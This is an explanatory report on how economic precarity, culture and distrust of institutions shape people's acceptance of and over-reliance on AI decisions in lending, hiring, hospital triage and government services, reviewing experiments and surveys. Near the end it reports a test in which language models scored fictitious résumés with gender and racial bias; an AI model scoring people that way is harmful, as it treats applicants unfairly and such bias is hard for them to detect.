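# How culture, economic precarity and distrust of institutions shape whether people accept or overtrust AI decisions

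## What it means to accept, rely on and overtrust an AI decision

Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about individuals, or to recommend decisions for an employee to approve. A system may score a loan application, flag a benefit claim as suspicious or rank job candidates. Many people go along with the result, partly because of how well the system works and partly because of their culture, their finances and their opinion of the institutions around them.

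Suppose a woman who runs a market stall applies for a loan on her phone, and the lender's software refuses her. She tells her sister that the machine must be right, and she does not appeal. She may have confidence in the software. She may only think it is fairer than the officers at the local branch, who she believes lend to their relatives. She may need this lender again and not want to make trouble, or she may think arguing is pointless because nobody else will lend to her. A questionnaire that asked only whether she accepted the decision would record the same answer in every case.

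### Acceptance, trust and obedience

The stallholder is the *decision subject*, the person whom an automated decision concerns. The lender is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions. *Acceptance* means going along with an AI decision, or saying that one would, whether or not the decision is correct. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output, as the stallholder would if she gave up her plan for a second stall because the software had scored her as unable to repay.

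Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match whether people accept or rely on an AI decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and separates trust, which people report, from reliance, which an observer can record. It notes that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risks, so more trust does not necessarily mean more reliance.

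Researchers do not always distinguish acceptance from trust. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition of trust that includes the willingness to accept AI. Under that definition, the stallholder's silence comes close to counting as trust, regardless of why she kept silent.

*Overtrust* is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, so diagnosing it requires some knowledge of how often the system is wrong. It shows in behaviour as *over-reliance*, which is following the system when it is wrong. One route to over-reliance is *automation bias*, in which a user or reviewer defers to automated output and overlooks signs of error. *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022), a study of users in India, uses the term *AI authority* for AI's power to influence people who regard that power as legitimate without adequate evidence of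 what the system can do.

A person can also obey a decision they believe may be wrong, because objecting is costly or risky, or seems useless. This is *compliance without trust*, and to an observer it looks just like over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise definitions from several disciplines and describe over-reliance as typically unintentional and as arising from misplaced trust or expectations. That description fits badly with a borrower who suspects a mistake but keeps quiet, because the borrower's trust and expectations are not misplaced. Publishing the system's error rate might correct someone who overtrusts it, but would do little for a borrower who already has doubts and cannot risk voicing them.

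She lives in *economic precarity*, meaning she has an insecure income and few alternatives, so losing a loan, benefit or job would do her serious harm. *Institutional mistrust* is the belief that courts, banks, agencies or officials are biased, corrupt or incompetent. It may make the software look better to her if she distrusts the loan officers it replaces, or worse if she distrusts the company that runs it.

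*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses a system that predicts illness to raise a customer's premium. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, the customer has grounds for distrust because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. Trust and distrust can also coexist, since the customer might believe the medical prediction but object to how the insurer uses it.

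Two main safeguards protect against wrong decisions. *Contestation* means challenging a decision and having it reviewed by someone who can reverse it, so it depends on the people subject to a decision speaking up. *Human oversight* means assigning people to monitor an AI system, override its outputs or stop it, which depends on those reviewers noticing errors.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

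Much of the older research addressed the narrower question of whether people who are free to choose prefer a human's judgment or an algorithm's. Preferring the human is called *algorithm aversion*, and preferring the algorithm is called *algorithm appreciation*. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants staked a bonus on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's, for instance of how well business students would perform. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not. This held even though 610 of the 741 participants who saw both the person and the model make forecasts saw the model do better.

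Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The two results conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Seeing errors put people off, and a decision subject rarely sees them. The stallholder knows about one refusal, but not how the software's other predictions turned out.

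The review *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to help explain why people sometimes prefer AI and sometimes prefer humans. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, but preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations when either condition failed.

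Both conditions concern perceptions, which differ with a person's position. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking résumés as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal. Borrowers and lenders may well differ in the same way. The review also found stronger appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment. That seems to conflict with the simple idea that financially insecure people prefer machines, though a national unemployment rate is a poor measure of the participants' own finances.

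Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context and is often an artefact of the study's design.

### Measuring over-reliance

Preferring algorithms is not in itself an error, so researchers need to know which outputs were wrong to tell whether a person relies on a system too much or too little. The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the person follows, and the matching measure of under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects.

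In this example, which uses invented numbers, a system answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. Because each case has only two possible answers, a person who rejects the system's answer is right only when the system is wrong. Ana and Ben each work through all 100 cases.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Acceptance | 80% | 80% |
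| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Correct results | 72 + 12 = 84 | 64 + 4 = 68 |

Ana and Ben accept the system's outputs at the same rate. The system would score 80 alone, and Ana improves on that because she catches 12 of its errors and rejects only 8 right answers. Ben lowers the score because he accepts four in five outputs whether they are right or wrong.

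The example is not a fluke of the numbers. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *u* for under-reliance and *o* for over-reliance. Then

acceptance = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

With *p* at 0.8 and acceptance at 0.8, *o* can take any value from 0 to 1. Out of 100 outputs, someone who follows all 80 right ones and no wrong ones gets 100 correct results, while someone who follows 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones gets 60. Acceptance alone therefore cannot show overtrust. If the error rate is also known, acceptance can show the minimum number of wrong outputs a person followed. For example, a person who accepts 95 of this system's 100 outputs must have followed at least 15 wrong ones. A survey question about AI in general gives no error rate, so its answers cannot be used this way.

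A high over-reliance score does not prove overtrust. Someone who would be right in only 60 cases unaided, and who cannot tell which outputs are wrong, does best to follow the system every time. Their over-reliance is then 100%, although their opinion of the system may be accurate. The borrower who obeys out of fear would also score high.

Some researchers use a stricter count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first gives the right answer and then switches to wrong advice. This is reasonable, because someone who reaches the same wrong answer as the system unaided has not deferred to it. Among their 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that 10 used the simple approach, 10 used measures based on the person's first answer, and 2 examined whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The stricter count requires a recorded first answer, which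 researchers can collect in a laboratory but lenders have no reason to collect. The simple share is therefore usually more practical for decision subjects, but percentages from the two kinds of study cannot be compared.

### What surveys, imagined choices and interviews can show

Most research on public attitudes to AI does not record over-reliance. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% used surveys, 12.4% used experiments inside surveys and 8.4% used interviews. Western and northern countries dominate the sample. The United States accounts for 28.3% of the papers and India for 5.6%.

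A survey with a well-drawn sample can estimate how many people say they would accept an AI decision, and whether that answer is correlated with low income or distrust of the courts, but it does not establish the cause. If people who distrust banks are also more willing to accept lending software, the distrust may explain the acceptance, or a humiliating visit to a branch may explain both. Rating scales are also hard to interpret, because the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that analysts who treat such answers as exact quantities can find effects that do not exist, miss real ones and, in extreme cases, get the direction of an effect wrong.

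Another problem is agreeable answering, the habit of saying yes to whatever statement the interviewer reads out. If 20 respondents in 100 agree with everything and the other 80 split evenly, 60% will agree that they would accept an AI decision, and 60% will agree that they would refuse it. Researchers can detect this by giving one statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. Agreeable answering also creates false correlations. A respondent who says yes to "I trust the tax office" and yes to "I would accept a decision by the tax office's AI" may only be being polite both times.

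Where criticism is risky, people may hide their opinions. Respondents who doubt that a survey is anonymous have good reason to praise both the ministry and its software, so their high stated trust partly reflects caution. Researchers can partly address this with a list experiment. They give everyone a list of harmless statements, add one sensitive statement for a random half of the sample, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the average is 2.0 for the shorter list and 2.3 for the longer one, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. The method works for only a few questions at a time and needs large samples, so most surveys don't use it.

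Experiments with imagined choices are better at isolating causes. Participants read a short story about a decision and say how they would judge it. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) uses a story close to the stallholder's. A finance company's automated system refuses a $71,000 loan to an applicant who earns $3,069 a month and has a good credit history, and it lists the factors it took into account. Researchers can change a single detail in a story like this, such as whether software or a loan officer refuses the applicant, and randomly assign participants to the versions. If the answers then differ by more than chance would produce, that detail is the cause.

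People who read a hypothetical story in an experiment haven't lost a loan and don't have to face the same lender next year. Such experiments probably understate compliance without trust, because the pressures that cause it are mostly missing. What people say can also differ from what they do. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation of AI was more pronounced in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Only behavioural tests, which show people wrong outputs and record what they do, measure over-reliance directly.

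Interviews are the best way to learn what the stallholder meant. In an hour, she can explain that she was thinking of the branch manager, a reason a questionnaire might never have listed. But a few dozen interviews cannot show how common her reason is, and people explaining a past decision may make it sound more reasoned than it was. Borrowers still in debt may also be afraid that the interviewer is connected to the lender, especially if the lender introduced them. An interviewer can at least ask about particular events, come back another day and notice when the account changes.

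## How distrust of human officials makes an algorithm look fairer

If the stallholder prefers the lending software because she expects the branch manager to favour his relatives, she is comparing the software with him. She expects it to treat her like anyone else because it has no relatives and gains nothing by refusing her. She still doesn't know how well it predicts who will repay a loan.

A loan applicant prefers the software when she expects it to be fairer than the branch manager. A rumour about bribes at the branch lowers her expectations of the manager, which can be enough to change her preference even if her view of the software stays the same. How fair she expects the software to be is also no guide to its accuracy. A coin toss treats every applicant alike but is useless for predicting repayment. Software that a bank built from the manager's past decisions may also favour the same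 families he did.

### Why a machine seems impartial

Many people seem to assume that machines are impartial before anyone gives them a reason to. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 120 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. An experienced human resources manager would decide at one company using personal judgment, and an AI program would decide at the other using large amounts of data. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18. The descriptions did not mention bias, although the words "personal judgment" may have hinted at it.

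People also see less discrimination in a decision made by an AI than in the same decision made by a human. Li and colleagues found this in seven studies with 1,757 participants. In one study, they traced the difference to perceived motives, because participants thought of the AI as neutral and the human as selfish or malicious. In another, they ruled out the explanation that people find AI more predictable. Participants saw even less discrimination when the algorithm was highly adaptive. This is a little worrying, because an algorithm that adapts by learning from past decisions can pick up the bias in them.

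Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, connect such reactions to *mechanical objectivity*. Daston and Galison use this term for the belief that technology depicts reality better than people do because it has no values or interests of its own. People once believed this of photographs and X-rays. Those who believe it of an algorithm overlook the people who choose its data and goals.

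Seeing an algorithm as fairer than a person can also affect how people behave. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) describes a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers their lists of items to collect. Workers who got their lists from the terminal thought them fairer, and they picked items almost 20% more efficiently.

### Choosing between two hospitals

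In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tested whether information about unequal outcomes makes people more likely to choose an algorithm over a human. They ran four studies in 2020 with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore. Each participant imagined having COVID-19 symptoms and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients got priority (triage) and one where an algorithm did.

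Study 1 had 1,060 Black and White American participants. Everyone read that hospitals were running short of equipment such as ventilators. About half, chosen at random, also read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths. This group also read that the cause was unclear, but some evidence suggested white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the hospital with the doctor) to 5 (definitely the one with the algorithm).

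Reading about the disparity raised the average from 2.04 to 2.77. Studies 2 and 3 used the same scale, and preference for the algorithm rose there too:

| Study and participants | Without the text on disparities | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Black Americans | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| Study 1, White Americans | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Study 2, students in Singapore | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| Study 3, Black Americans | 2.05 | 2.60 |
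| Study 3, White Americans | 2.00 | 2.17 |

The highest figure, 3.09, is only around the midpoint of the scale. On average, Black participants who read about the deaths in Chicago no longer preferred the doctor, but they had little preference for the algorithm either. The text also told them that doctors might be biased, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected, and others may have been responding to the accusation rather than the inequality.

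Study 2 addressed this problem by using a text that didn't mention doctors' bias. The participants were 416 students at a university in Singapore, and the text described how low-paid foreign workers, who slept 12 to 20 to a room, accounted for over 95% of the country's confirmed cases. Preference for the algorithm still rose because of students who placed themselves low on a ten-step ladder of social standing. It did not change among those who placed themselves high. This seems unlikely to be a considered judgement about doctors, since crowded dormitories spread infection no matter who runs triage. Perhaps any reminder of inequality makes people who feel low in social standing warier of human discretion.

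In Study 4, 860 Americans chose between a hospital that used an algorithm and one that relied on a doctor. The text in this study said only that COVID-19 killed Black, Latino and Indigenous people at three times the rate of White people. It raised the share choosing the algorithm from 19% to 26%, though most still chose the doctor. The share rose from 21% to 33% among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, and from 17% to 20% among White participants, an increase that chance could easily produce. The difference between the two groups' responses to the text could also be due to chance, both in this study and in Study 3.

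Bigman and colleagues suspected that inequality makes an algorithm more appealing by weakening doctors' authority. In Study 3, participants rated statements such as one that a patient who disagrees with a doctor's orders should obey anyway. Among Black participants, reading about the disparities lowered the average rating from 3.34 to 3.05 on a five-point scale, and those who gave doctors less authority liked the algorithm more. White participants' ratings did not change significantly. Weakened authority accounts for 0.06 of the 0.55 points by which Black participants shifted toward the algorithm, so about nine-tenths of the shift must have another explanation. A separate measure of trust in physicians did not explain any of it. The researchers tested the idea only in this study, where the text about disparities again named doctors' bias, and they describe their evidence for it as limited.

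The researchers dropped people who failed a question about whether the text had mentioned disparities, which removed 246 of the 662 students in Singapore. Although it is reasonable to exclude people who did not read the text, this question removed those who missed the disparities in one group and those who imagined them in the other, so the people left may differ in more than what they read. Including everyone made no difference to the results of Studies 1 and 2, but it weakened the effect in Studies 3 and 4. If the text really did nothing, a gap at least that large would still turn up in about 9% and 7% of such studies, respectively, which is above the usual limit of 5%.

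The effect seems real to me across the four studies, though its size is uncertain. Studies 1 and 3 used the same text with similar people a few weeks apart, and the average shift fell from 0.73 points to 0.36. To explain the drop, Bigman and colleagues suggest that the protests after the killing of George Floyd had already made everyone think about inequality, or that people had become less afraid of hospitals running out of ventilators.

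None of the participants learned how the algorithm set priorities or how often it was right, so their preference for it was not based on evidence about its performance.

### When the suspect is one particular evaluator

In three studies with 1,107 participants in the United States, Pethig and Kroenung changed one fact about a single evaluator, whereas the statistics about Chicago cast doubt on doctors in general.

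In the first, unemployed people looking for work could win 50 cents if an evaluator rated their chances of finding a job within six months above another participant's. They chose whether the evaluator was a human or an algorithm. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the human was a man, compared with 39% when the human was a woman. Only 76 women took part, so the difference amounts to the choices of about ten people. Among the 42 men, 71% chose the algorithm over a woman and 60% chose it over a man, a difference that may be due to chance.

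The second study asked people to imagine applying for their dream job. Of the 164 women, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. The original sample had shown a smaller gap, 44% against 31%, which chance could explain. The researchers then recruited 200 more people. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. Pethig and Kroenung disclose the addition, and the first study's similar result makes a fluke less plausible.

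The third study comes closest to measuring *M* and *H* directly. In it, 288 women imagined applying for a role in a new part of their company and rated how objective they expected the algorithm and the human resources manager to be. On an 11-point scale, women rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one. The more objective a woman thought the algorithm was compared with the manager, the more she preferred it. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two groups' ratings narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, and the difference in their preferences only just reached it.

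Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to choose between an AI and a biased human for decisions about a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan, and varied the direction of the human's bias. When the bias favoured the participant, 37% chose the AI, compared with 81% when it went against them. When participants knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. So people did not object to bias in itself, and many chose a human who was biased in their favour. Participants also read that the AI would ignore characteristics such as race and gender, which real applicants have little means of checking.

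A follow-up with 318 people included no such promise. Participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. Among those who imagined being respected, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most people in even the second group chose the human.

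Bigman and colleagues argue that self-interest cannot fully explain the shift in preference towards the algorithm, because White participants shifted too. However, the shift among White participants was clear only in their first study, and Claudy and colleagues' results suggest that self-interest explains much of the preference for algorithms.

Bribery should have a similar effect. An official who takes bribes favours whoever can pay, so an applicant with money or a cousin in the office has reason to prefer a human decision, and everyone else has reason to prefer the software. This is an inference, since the officials in these experiments were prejudiced but did not ask for money. Unlike prejudice, bribery can also shift to the people who work with the software. The clerk who enters the applicant's income can take a bribe, and so can the supervisor who is able to override the result. An applicant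 who trusts the software because it has no use for money may therefore still get a corrupt decision on the loan.

### A comparison without an accusation

Most of these experiments gave participants some reason to suspect the human, but the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes one that didn't. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI making the decision and once with human recruiters. A random half answered about the AI first, and the rest answered about the recruiters first. More than 11,000 people took part, in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

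People who had just thought about human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* explains that people who answered questions about AI first worried more about the recruiters. In the stallholder example, thinking about the manager raises *M*, and thinking about the software lowers *H*. Both changes favour the software, and neither required any information about it or the manager.

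Question order can also affect survey answers for mundane reasons. Someone who has just rated recruiters poorly may rate AI higher just to show that they see a difference. But they would still be comparing the two, and a public debate about replacing officials with software invites the same comparison. The university reports the direction of the two shifts but not their size, so it is unclear how much a politician or a vendor could gain by exploiting them. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on the failings of human officials when they should be showing that a particular system is fair.

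People's beliefs about the causes of inequality may also affect how much they favor algorithms. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 participants, in settings that included healthcare and recruitment. People who attributed economic inequality to causes outside the individual had a stronger preference for algorithmic decisions. Perhaps people who blame poverty on a rigged system also expect those who run it to make unfair decisions. The experiments averaged under 140 participants each, which is small for detecting modest effects.

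### When people still prefer a person

People often prefer a human decision-maker even when they think a machine is less biased. In Claudy and colleagues' first study, participants rated the AI as more impartial, but 77% chose the human manager to decide about them. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Of the 28 or so who chose the AI, 93% gave its lack of bias as a reason.

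Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, calls a similar pattern *bias tolerance*. Across four studies with 3,121 participants, people saw algorithmic decisions as less biased than human ones but trusted them less and were less satisfied with them. Demirdag attributes this to people valuing the emotional side of human judgement more than they mind its bias. The pattern was limited in tasks where emotion is of little use, such as handling data or buying material goods.

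Alternatively, people may not think the machine is fairer in the first place. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 970 Americans to imagine that a reviewer was checking their welfare application. Each participant saw three pairs of reviewers and picked one from each pair. The reviewers were either algorithms or government employees, and their race, gender and years of training varied at random so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Being human raised a reviewer's chance of being picked by about 10 percentage points. Having five or six years of training, rather than less than one, raised it by about 30 points.

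Participants expected officials to apply equity better than algorithms, with 38% higher odds of a favourable rating, and to be about as consistent. This runs against the comparison mechanism, which depends on people expecting officials to do worse. However, the scenario did not mention bias, and people may not expect much bias in checking a form for completeness.

Black participants clearly preferred a Black official to an algorithm, but had no clear preference when the official was not Black. Gaozhao and Wright had predicted that people from minorities would turn to AI in that case, but these participants did not. Black participants in Bigman and colleagues' study responded similarly, at the midpoint of the scale. Women in the welfare study, by contrast, treated male and female officials alike when the alternative was an algorithm.

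Policing may be different from welfare. Gaozhao and Wright cite a 2021 study by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants, but not White ones, were more likely to rate automation above police officers for issuing traffic tickets. A Black driver may have much stronger reasons to fear a police officer than a welfare applicant has to fear someone checking forms.

### When people choose the algorithm for other reasons

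People sometimes prefer an algorithm for reasons other than distrust of humans. Chugunova and Luhan ran an online experiment with 362 participants from a pool at the University of Hamburg. People earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, and the researchers then paired the participants. In the main part of the experiment, participants could choose whether a human or an algorithm would divide each pair's tokens.

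The researchers used a standard psychological method to create room for bias. They first asked everyone whether they preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. In one version of the experiment, nobody learned the others' answers, so the human could not favour people who shared their taste. In the other version, the human and both participants knew the answers.

Participants chose the algorithm about as often when the human could discriminate (63.89% of choices) as when bias was impossible (63.25%). The direction of the possible bias made no difference either. Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time when the human shared only their taste and 65% when the human shared only the other person's.

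Two features of the design may explain this. A shared taste in paintings gives people little reason to expect ill treatment, particularly from someone who gets the same pay whatever they decide. Participants also read that the algorithm relied on a survey of several hundred people about what a fair division would be, while the human was one stranger instructed to be fair, and some may have liked deferring to the larger group.

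The preference also did not extend to the decisions themselves. Participants judged human and algorithmic decisions equally fair but were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. They reacted worst to divisions that fitted no recognizable principle of fairness, and the algorithm was more likely to make these because it drew its decisions at random, weighted by the survey answers. If one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, for example, it left the tokens alone about 76% of the time and split them about 22% of the time. Choosing an algorithm to decide therefore does not mean accepting its decision. *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly notes that lay people's appreciation of algorithms can easily turn into aversion.

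### What separates the cases

Several of the experiments recorded a simple choice, so their results can go side by side. The figures are the share of people, or of choices in the last row, that went to the algorithm:

| Experiment | Less reason to expect bias from the human | More reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues, hospitals | 19% | 26% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, unemployed women | 39% | 66% |
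| Pethig and Kroenung, women imagining a job application | 25% | 46% |
| Claudy and colleagues, four kinds of decision | 37% | 81% |
| Claudy and colleagues, job interview | 19% | 41% |
| Chugunova and Luhan, dividing tokens | 63% | 65% |

Distrust of the human explains the difference between the columns. The difference was largest when participants read explicitly that the human was biased against them, and it disappeared when a painting was their only reason for suspicion. Bigman and colleagues' text fell between these two, giving participants a general reason for concern but no information about the doctor they would meet.

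The range in the first column, from 19% to 63%, probably has more to do with the task and how the researchers described the algorithm, since distrust does not explain it. People were most reluctant to use the algorithm when they imagined being short of breath or facing an interview, and most willing when they were told why its decisions would be fair. In three of the six rows, a majority still chose the human even when they had more reason to expect bias.

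Who the human decision-maker is also matters. A woman facing a female evaluator, or a Black applicant facing a Black official, may distrust the institution but still see that person as likely to understand them. Replacing that person with software takes this away. All these experiments presented the algorithm as an alternative to a distrusted human, rather than as a tool of an institution that participants already distrusted.

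### Whether the machine deserves the preference

Whether preferring software to a biased official is overtrust depends on which of them makes more errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 applicants without connections would all repay their loans, and that the manager refuses 30 of them. If the software refuses 20, the applicants are right to prefer it, even though it wrongly refuses one in five. If it refuses 40, they are worse off with the software, even though they are right that the manager is biased. They need both error rates to tell which situation they are in, and the manager's bias is evidence only about the manager's.

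AI sometimes does assess people better than humans do. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports a field experiment in which an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding employment substantially better than human recruiters did. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

In other cases the algorithm has biases of its own. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test, published in May 2025, in which five language models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The researchers assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names that signalled gender and race. The scores showed bias on both. Newer models have since replaced the five, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is now. It does show that those models were biased even though they had no relatives to favour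 and nothing to gain from a bribe.

Pethig and Kroenung based the questions in their first study on those that Austria's public employment service had developed for an algorithm to predict unemployed people's chances of finding work. That algorithm gave women lower chances than men with the same characteristics. Yet many of the women in the study who wanted to avoid a man's judgement chose an algorithm for the same task.

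People who believe that machines have no motives can also fail to notice when such errors harm them. An applicant who suspects that a manager rejected her out of prejudice has a reason to complain. If software rejects her on the same grounds, she may see no discrimination, and Li and colleagues warn that this makes biased systems harder to detect.

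## When distrust of an institution extends to its AI

If the stallholder believes the whole bank cheats small customers, she has little reason to expect better from its software. The same bank that employs the branch manager bought the software, chose the past loans used to train it and set the score below which it refuses people. She may even expect worse from the software, because she can at least plead with the manager. If she worries only that the manager favours relatives, she might prefer the software.

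Distrust of institutions can push people away from AI as well as towards it. When a survey names the government as the deployer, people who distrust the government tend to think less of its AI. Several studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed also suggest that trust in AI depends on trust in the institution that deploys it.

### What people expect from government AI

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, added a question about AI to its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions. Its report *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives the results. People rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes: better tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human control of critical decisions, openness about where they use AI, and fair treatment. A rating of 6 or more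 counted as confident.

On average across the member countries, 35% of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, 25% of one or two, 19% of three or four, and 22% of five or six. The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is a little strong because that group would include anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" every time. Up to a quarter of people gave one of those answers to any one question.

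In the OECD's findings, 43% of people were confident of better services, but only 35% were confident of fair treatment and 32% that agencies would protect their information. The job applicants, by contrast, assumed that an AI program would be more impartial than a manager. The questions differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that the OECD's were about government agencies and the experiment's were about a machine.

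People who trust their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. Those who felt they might face discrimination were more sceptical than average, and 40% were confident of none of the outcomes. Yet concern about discrimination might also lead people to welcome a machine, as many women did when the alternative was a male evaluator. Financially insecure people were also less hopeful about the government's use of AI, with 19% confident of five or six outcomes, 9 percentage points fewer than people without financial worries.

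The OECD also compared many opinions about government to see which best predicted optimism about its AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the strongest predictor. Trust in the national government and the civil service mattered too, but less. I would not read too much into the first result, because expecting the government to handle new technology well is almost the same as being optimistic about its AI. Some respondents may also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would strengthen the link.

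### Why the pattern can vanish between countries

Although trusting individuals are more optimistic about government AI, the OECD found that trusting countries are not necessarily so. Both can be true at once. Imagine two countries with 100 people each:

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 80 | 40 |
| Optimists among them | 32 (40%) | 20 (50%) |
| Optimists among the rest | 3 of 20 (15%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
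| All optimists | 35 | 35 |

In each country, people who trust the government are 25 percentage points more likely to be optimistic about its AI. Only 40% of Southlanders trust the government, compared with 80% of Northlanders, and this difference alone would make Southland's share of optimists 10 points lower. But Southlanders are also 10 points more likely to be optimistic than Northlanders with the same attitude to government, so the two countries have the same share of optimists. The percentage of optimists is *c* + 25*s*, where *s* is the share of people who trust the government and *c* is the percentage of optimists among those who don't. That gives 15 + 25 × 0.8 = 35 in Northland and 25 + 25 × 0.4 = 35 in Southland.

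Many things could raise or lower *c*. Southland's offices may be so slow that almost any machine would be an improvement. Northland's newspapers may have covered a scandal like the one in the Netherlands, where a government system wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud. Such news could make even people who generally trust the state wary of its AI.

Trust in government is related to optimism about AI within both countries, although the bottom row of the table alone suggests otherwise. Using that row to judge individuals' attitudes would be an *ecological fallacy*, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. The reverse inference also fails, so a minister in a high-trust country cannot assume that the public will welcome the government's AI just because trusting individuals tend to.

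### Trust in government in the United Kingdom and Japan

The size of the relationship is easier to judge from a survey that also asked people about AI in general. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) asked online panels in November 2024 whether they would support AI performing simple and complex tasks in public administration. It analysed answers from 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan.

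Support was higher in Japan. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.08 for simple tasks and 2.75 for complex ones, compared with 2.72 and 2.23 in the United Kingdom. Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine work. That seems to overstate support in the United Kingdom, where both averages were below the midpoint.

The researchers then compared people of the same age, sex, education, political leaning, appetite for risk and trust in other people. In the United Kingdom, each extra point of trust in government, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks. The predicted gap between people who trust government least and most is therefore about 0.8 points. In Japan, the gap is just under half a point. In both countries, trust in other people was roughly half as strongly linked to support, so a generally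 trusting personality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The link shrank once the researchers also accounted for whether people found AI frightening, beneficial or useful to themselves. For simple tasks, it fell from 0.13 to 0.06 in the United Kingdom and from 0.08 to 0.05 in Japan. For complex tasks in the United Kingdom, the remaining link could be due to chance.

Trusting the government may lead people to believe that AI is beneficial, and this belief may lead them to support its use. If so, the larger figures are right, because the belief is part of how trust has its effect. Alternatively, cheerful people may think well of governments and technology alike, in which case the smaller figures are closer to the truth. A survey that questions people only once can't show which explanation is correct. Even on the larger figures, trust in government leaves most of the variation in support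 unexplained.

### AI in general and AI in government hands

Danes trust the state much more than Romanians do. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) note in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their parliament in spring 2026, while 90% of Danes and 45% of Romanians tended to trust their legal system.

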